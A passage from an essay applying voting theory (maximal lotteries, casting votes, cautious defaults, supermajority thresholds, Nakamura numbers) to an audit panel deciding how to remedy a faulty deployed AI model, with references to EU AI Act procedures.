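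Σ *p*(Y) × (margin of Y over X) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all options Y and a defeat counts as a negative margin. On average, an option drawn from the lottery at least ties with any fixed alternative. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets the whole probability.

For the 11-auditor panel, the lottery gives filtering (A) a 3/11 chance, limiting access (B) 5/11, retraining (C) 3/11 and further testing (D) none. Its average margin against A is 5/11 × 3 − 3/11 × 5 = 0, because B beats A by 3 votes and C loses to A by 5. Its average margin is also zero against B and C, and it is +1 against D because A, B and C each beat D by one vote.

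Brandl and Brandt (2026) note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that a panel with an odd number of members always has exactly one maximal lottery. They also prove that, under a few mild conditions, choosing by maximal lottery is the only method with two properties. First, if two panels would each accept a given lottery, the combined panel accepts it too. Second, if someone replaces an option with a group of variants that every auditor ranks next to each other, the group keeps the option's total probability and divides it as a vote among the variants alone would. Adding the version of limiting access with a longer application form would therefore leave the total for limiting access at 5/11.

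This protection requires every auditor to keep the variants together. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates can change a maximal lottery, however similar they are.

The probabilities can also change abruptly. One changed ranking could make further testing the Condorcet winner and raise its probability from zero to 100%. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes similar sensitivity in comparisons of AI models, where the lottery can shift with the mix of raters even when the majority winner of each pairwise comparison stays the same.

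A lottery is easiest to defend when the options are about equally good and the auditors differ only in what they want, but it is hard to defend when one option may be dangerous. An auditor who expects users to get around the filter within a day has no reason to trust it more because a lottery chose it. The draw also has to be public and final, or a company could keep asking for new draws until it liked the result.

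Ma and colleagues use the same mathematics but count every option with a positive probability as a winner, rather than picking one at random. For the 11 auditors, this eliminates the option of further testing and leaves the other three, so someone still has to choose among them.

### A casting vote

A panel can let its chair break ties. Bubboloni and Gori show that if one member has a special role, a panel of any size can have a decisive rule that treats the other members alike and all options alike. In the smallest cycle, if auditor 1 is the chair, the panel chooses filtering. The other two auditors both prefer retraining to filtering, but they know who decided and can ask for reasons.

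The power to break ties can also work against the chair. Suppose each auditor votes for one option instead of submitting a ranking, and the chair's choice wins if all three votes differ. The chair (ABC) votes for A. Auditor 2 (BCA) likes A least and can see that voting for B would probably lead to a three-way split, which A would win, so auditor 2 votes for C. Auditor 3 (CAB) also votes for C, and the chair's last choice wins by 2 to 1.

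Game theorists have called this the chairman's paradox since 1969. Alós-Ferrer (2022), in *The Trembling Chairman Paradox*, finds that both the paradoxical outcome and one in which the chair gets their first choice remain stable when each voter allows for occasional mistakes by the others. Only the paradoxical outcome remains if voters also assume that others make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones. A panel can make such manoeuvres harder by collecting sealed rankings from everyone, including the chair, and using the chair's ranking only if the rule ends in a tie.

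Some chairs break ties by following a convention instead of their own preference. The Speaker of Britain's House of Commons usually votes for further debate or, failing that, for leaving things as they are. This suits a parliament, where a new law should have a majority behind it, but an audit panel chair who followed the same convention would keep a faulty model in service.

An outside regulator can break the tie without giving any auditor more power than the others, and without the conflict of interest a company would have if it cast the deciding vote on its own model. The EU comes close to this arrangement. Under the European Commission's regulation on its scientific panel, the AI Office has two weeks to process a formal alert, and must then either start measures or close the alert. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.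 The experts advise the Commission, which is responsible for what it decides.

### A fixed order of options

A panel can also agree on an ordered list of options before it votes and give every tie to the tied option that is highest on the list. This treats all auditors alike and makes the result predictable, but it favors options higher on the list. In the tie that ranked pairs produced between limiting access and filtering, the winner is whichever is higher, so whoever wrote the list has decided the matter, perhaps months earlier and without knowing anything about the fault.

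Many committees have such an order without writing one down. Under the rules of the European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024), representatives of the EU's member states seek consensus and otherwise decide by a simple majority of members. The article on voting gives the chair no casting vote. A proposal without a majority fails, which in effect puts "no opinion" first in the order.

### Test again, or publish the disagreement

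A second vote is worthwhile if the auditors disagree about facts that tests can settle in time. If four auditors reject the filter because they expect users to get around it, a week of attacks on it could change their minds. A second vote is unlikely to help auditors who already agree on the facts, like the three specialists. The panel should therefore say in advance which test results would change whose ranking, and set a date for the second vote.

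If the 11-auditor panel postpones its decision to gather evidence and the model stays in service in the meantime, the company will be carrying out option D, the panel's Condorcet loser, without a vote.

The panel could instead publish its rankings and the result of every pairwise comparison, and say that it has no single recommendation. Feys's theory supports this for the smallest cycle, where the rankings do not distinguish the three options. It gives less support in the case of the 11 auditors, whose rankings do distinguish all four options. But a difference between two options does not show which is better, and in Feys's theory ordering them still involves a choice that the data do not determine.

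Publishing the cycle is honest, but it lets the company choose any of A, B and C and cite a majority that ranked that option above another. To make the report harder to misuse, the panel could require the company to name the majority it is overruling and explain why. A company that installed the filter would have to explain why it overruled the seven auditors who preferred limiting access.

The EU's regulation requires its scientific panel to publish opinions and recommendations that the AI Office requests, except where this would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or strategic interests. An audit panel would need a further exception for details that could help someone exploit a fault before the company repairs it, but it could still publish the votes.

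### Should ties go to the most cautious option?

The most obvious fixed order for a safety panel puts the strictest option first. The argument for this order is that a company can restore a sound model a week after suspending it, but nobody can undo the harm if a faulty model helps someone make a chemical weapon.

A simple calculation shows how strong this argument can be. Let *c* be the cost of suspending the model, *H* the harm if the fault is serious, *q* the probability that it is serious, and *s* the share of the harm that a suspension would prevent. Suspension is worth its cost if

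*q* × *s* × *H* > *c*.

If a serious fault would do 50 times as much harm as suspending the system, and suspension would prevent all of that harm, a 2% chance that the fault is serious is enough to justify suspension. A divided panel will often think the chance is higher than that.

The same formula shows when suspension is a mistake. If most users would switch to another model with the same fault, suspension might prevent only a fifth of the harm, and the required probability rises to 10%. If the fault would do only twice as much harm as suspension, the probability has to exceed 50% even when suspension works perfectly. Suspension can also harm safety, because security teams that use the model to find and repair weaknesses would lose it, while attackers might have other tools. A single default for every fault will therefore be too strict for some.

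A second objection is that a default rewards auditors for creating cycles. In the earlier example of strategic ranking, the options were filtering (A), limiting access (B) and retraining (C). Four auditors ranked them ABC, five BAC and two CAB, so filtering beat both alternatives. Suppose the panel's rule says that limiting access, as the strictest option, wins whenever there is no Condorcet winner. If four of the five auditors who prefer limiting access falsely submit BCA, retraining beats filtering by 6 to 5 and completes a cycle. The default then selects limiting access, which those four auditors wanted.

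The panel can reduce this danger by using a cycle-breaking rule first and the default only if that rule ends in a tie. Condorcet-Hare, for instance, would still choose filtering here. Even so, auditors who are happy with the default have little reason to compromise.

A company that chooses its own auditors also has an incentive to influence how much they disagree. If the default keeps the model in service, the company benefits from a divided panel and can hire specialists who are likely to defend different remedies. If the default is suspension, it benefits from hiring auditors who think alike.

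The third objection is that auditors may disagree about which option is the most cautious. Each of the three specialists could sincerely name a different one, because each remedy worked best against a different hazard. If the panel left this question until after the vote, it would have the same cycle again, so it has to agree on an order of strictness first. The Basel rule for conflicting credit ratings also relies on an order set in advance.

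"Test further" is especially misleading as a cautious default. More testing before release keeps a model away from the public, but once the model is in use, the public remains exposed during testing unless the company suspends the model, or at least the dangerous use. Auditors should therefore rank "test in service" and "suspend and test" as separate options.

A panel could also vote yes or no on a temporary suspension first, which cannot produce a cycle, and then rank the lasting remedies while the suspension is in force. In the 11-auditor panel, this might satisfy both the six who will not accept leaving the model in service during tests and the five who want tests before choosing a remedy. It might not satisfy auditors whose main concern is legitimate users, so the suspension should cover as little as possible and expire on a fixed date unless a majority renews it.

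The first vote need not require a majority. On the EU's scientific panel, a third of the members can authorise a request for information from a company, but a formal alert takes more than half. An audit panel could let a third of its members impose a short suspension. The lower threshold would catch more real dangers, but it would also let a small group repeatedly interrupt a useful service unless the panel limited how often the group could do so.

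### Requiring more than a simple majority

A panel can rule out cycles by requiring a larger majority before it says one option beats another. With 11 auditors and four options, requiring nine votes is enough. The majorities in a cycle of four options average at most three-quarters of the panel, or 33 votes in total, but nine votes each would take 36. In a cycle of three options, they average at most two-thirds, or 22 votes in total, but nine votes each would take 27.

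With eleven auditors, requiring a majority of eight votes would not be enough to prevent a cycle. If three auditors rank the options ABCD, three BCDA, three CDAB and two DABC, then A beats B by 8 to 3, B beats C by 8 to 3, C beats D by 9 to 2, and D beats A by 8 to 3.

In general, a threshold of *q* votes prevents cycles if *q* > *n*(*m* − 1)/*m*. In a small panel, this can mean near or complete unanimity:

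| Auditors | Votes needed with three options | Votes needed with four options |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 11 | 8 | 9 |
| 15 | 11 | 12 |

The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura proved a more general result in 1979. The Nakamura number of a voting rule is the smallest number of winning groups with no member who belongs to all of them. A rule always leaves at least one option unbeaten if there are fewer options than this number. When nine of 11 votes are needed, each winning group can leave out two auditors. Five such groups can leave out at most ten, so at least one auditor belongs to all five. With six groups, every auditor can be missing from at least one, so the Nakamura number is 6 and the rule always leaves an option unbeaten when there are five or fewer. For a simple majority of 11 auditors, the number is 3, which guarantees an unbeaten option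 only when there are two.

But more than one option can be unbeaten. In the original 11-auditor panel, the largest majority is the 8 to 3 vote for filtering over retraining. Beating another option takes nine votes, so all four options are unbeaten, including the one that six auditors rank last. The panel has no cycle, but it also has no decision, so the outcome is whatever default it adopted.

If changing the default takes nine votes on a panel of 11 auditors, the panel would probably fall short often. Suppose 80% of all qualified experts prefer one option to another, and the panel is a random sample of them. The chance that at least nine of the 11 share that preference is only 62%. Any three auditors can also block a change, so a high threshold gives considerable power to whoever chose the default.

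A shorter list of options lowers the number of votes needed to prevent a cycle. If the panel decided separately whether to test further and ranked only the three remedies, eight votes would be enough. Filtering would then beat retraining, leaving filtering and limiting access unbeaten. A simple majority vote between those two would choose limiting access by 7 to 4, although seven auditors would rather retrain the model than limit access to it.
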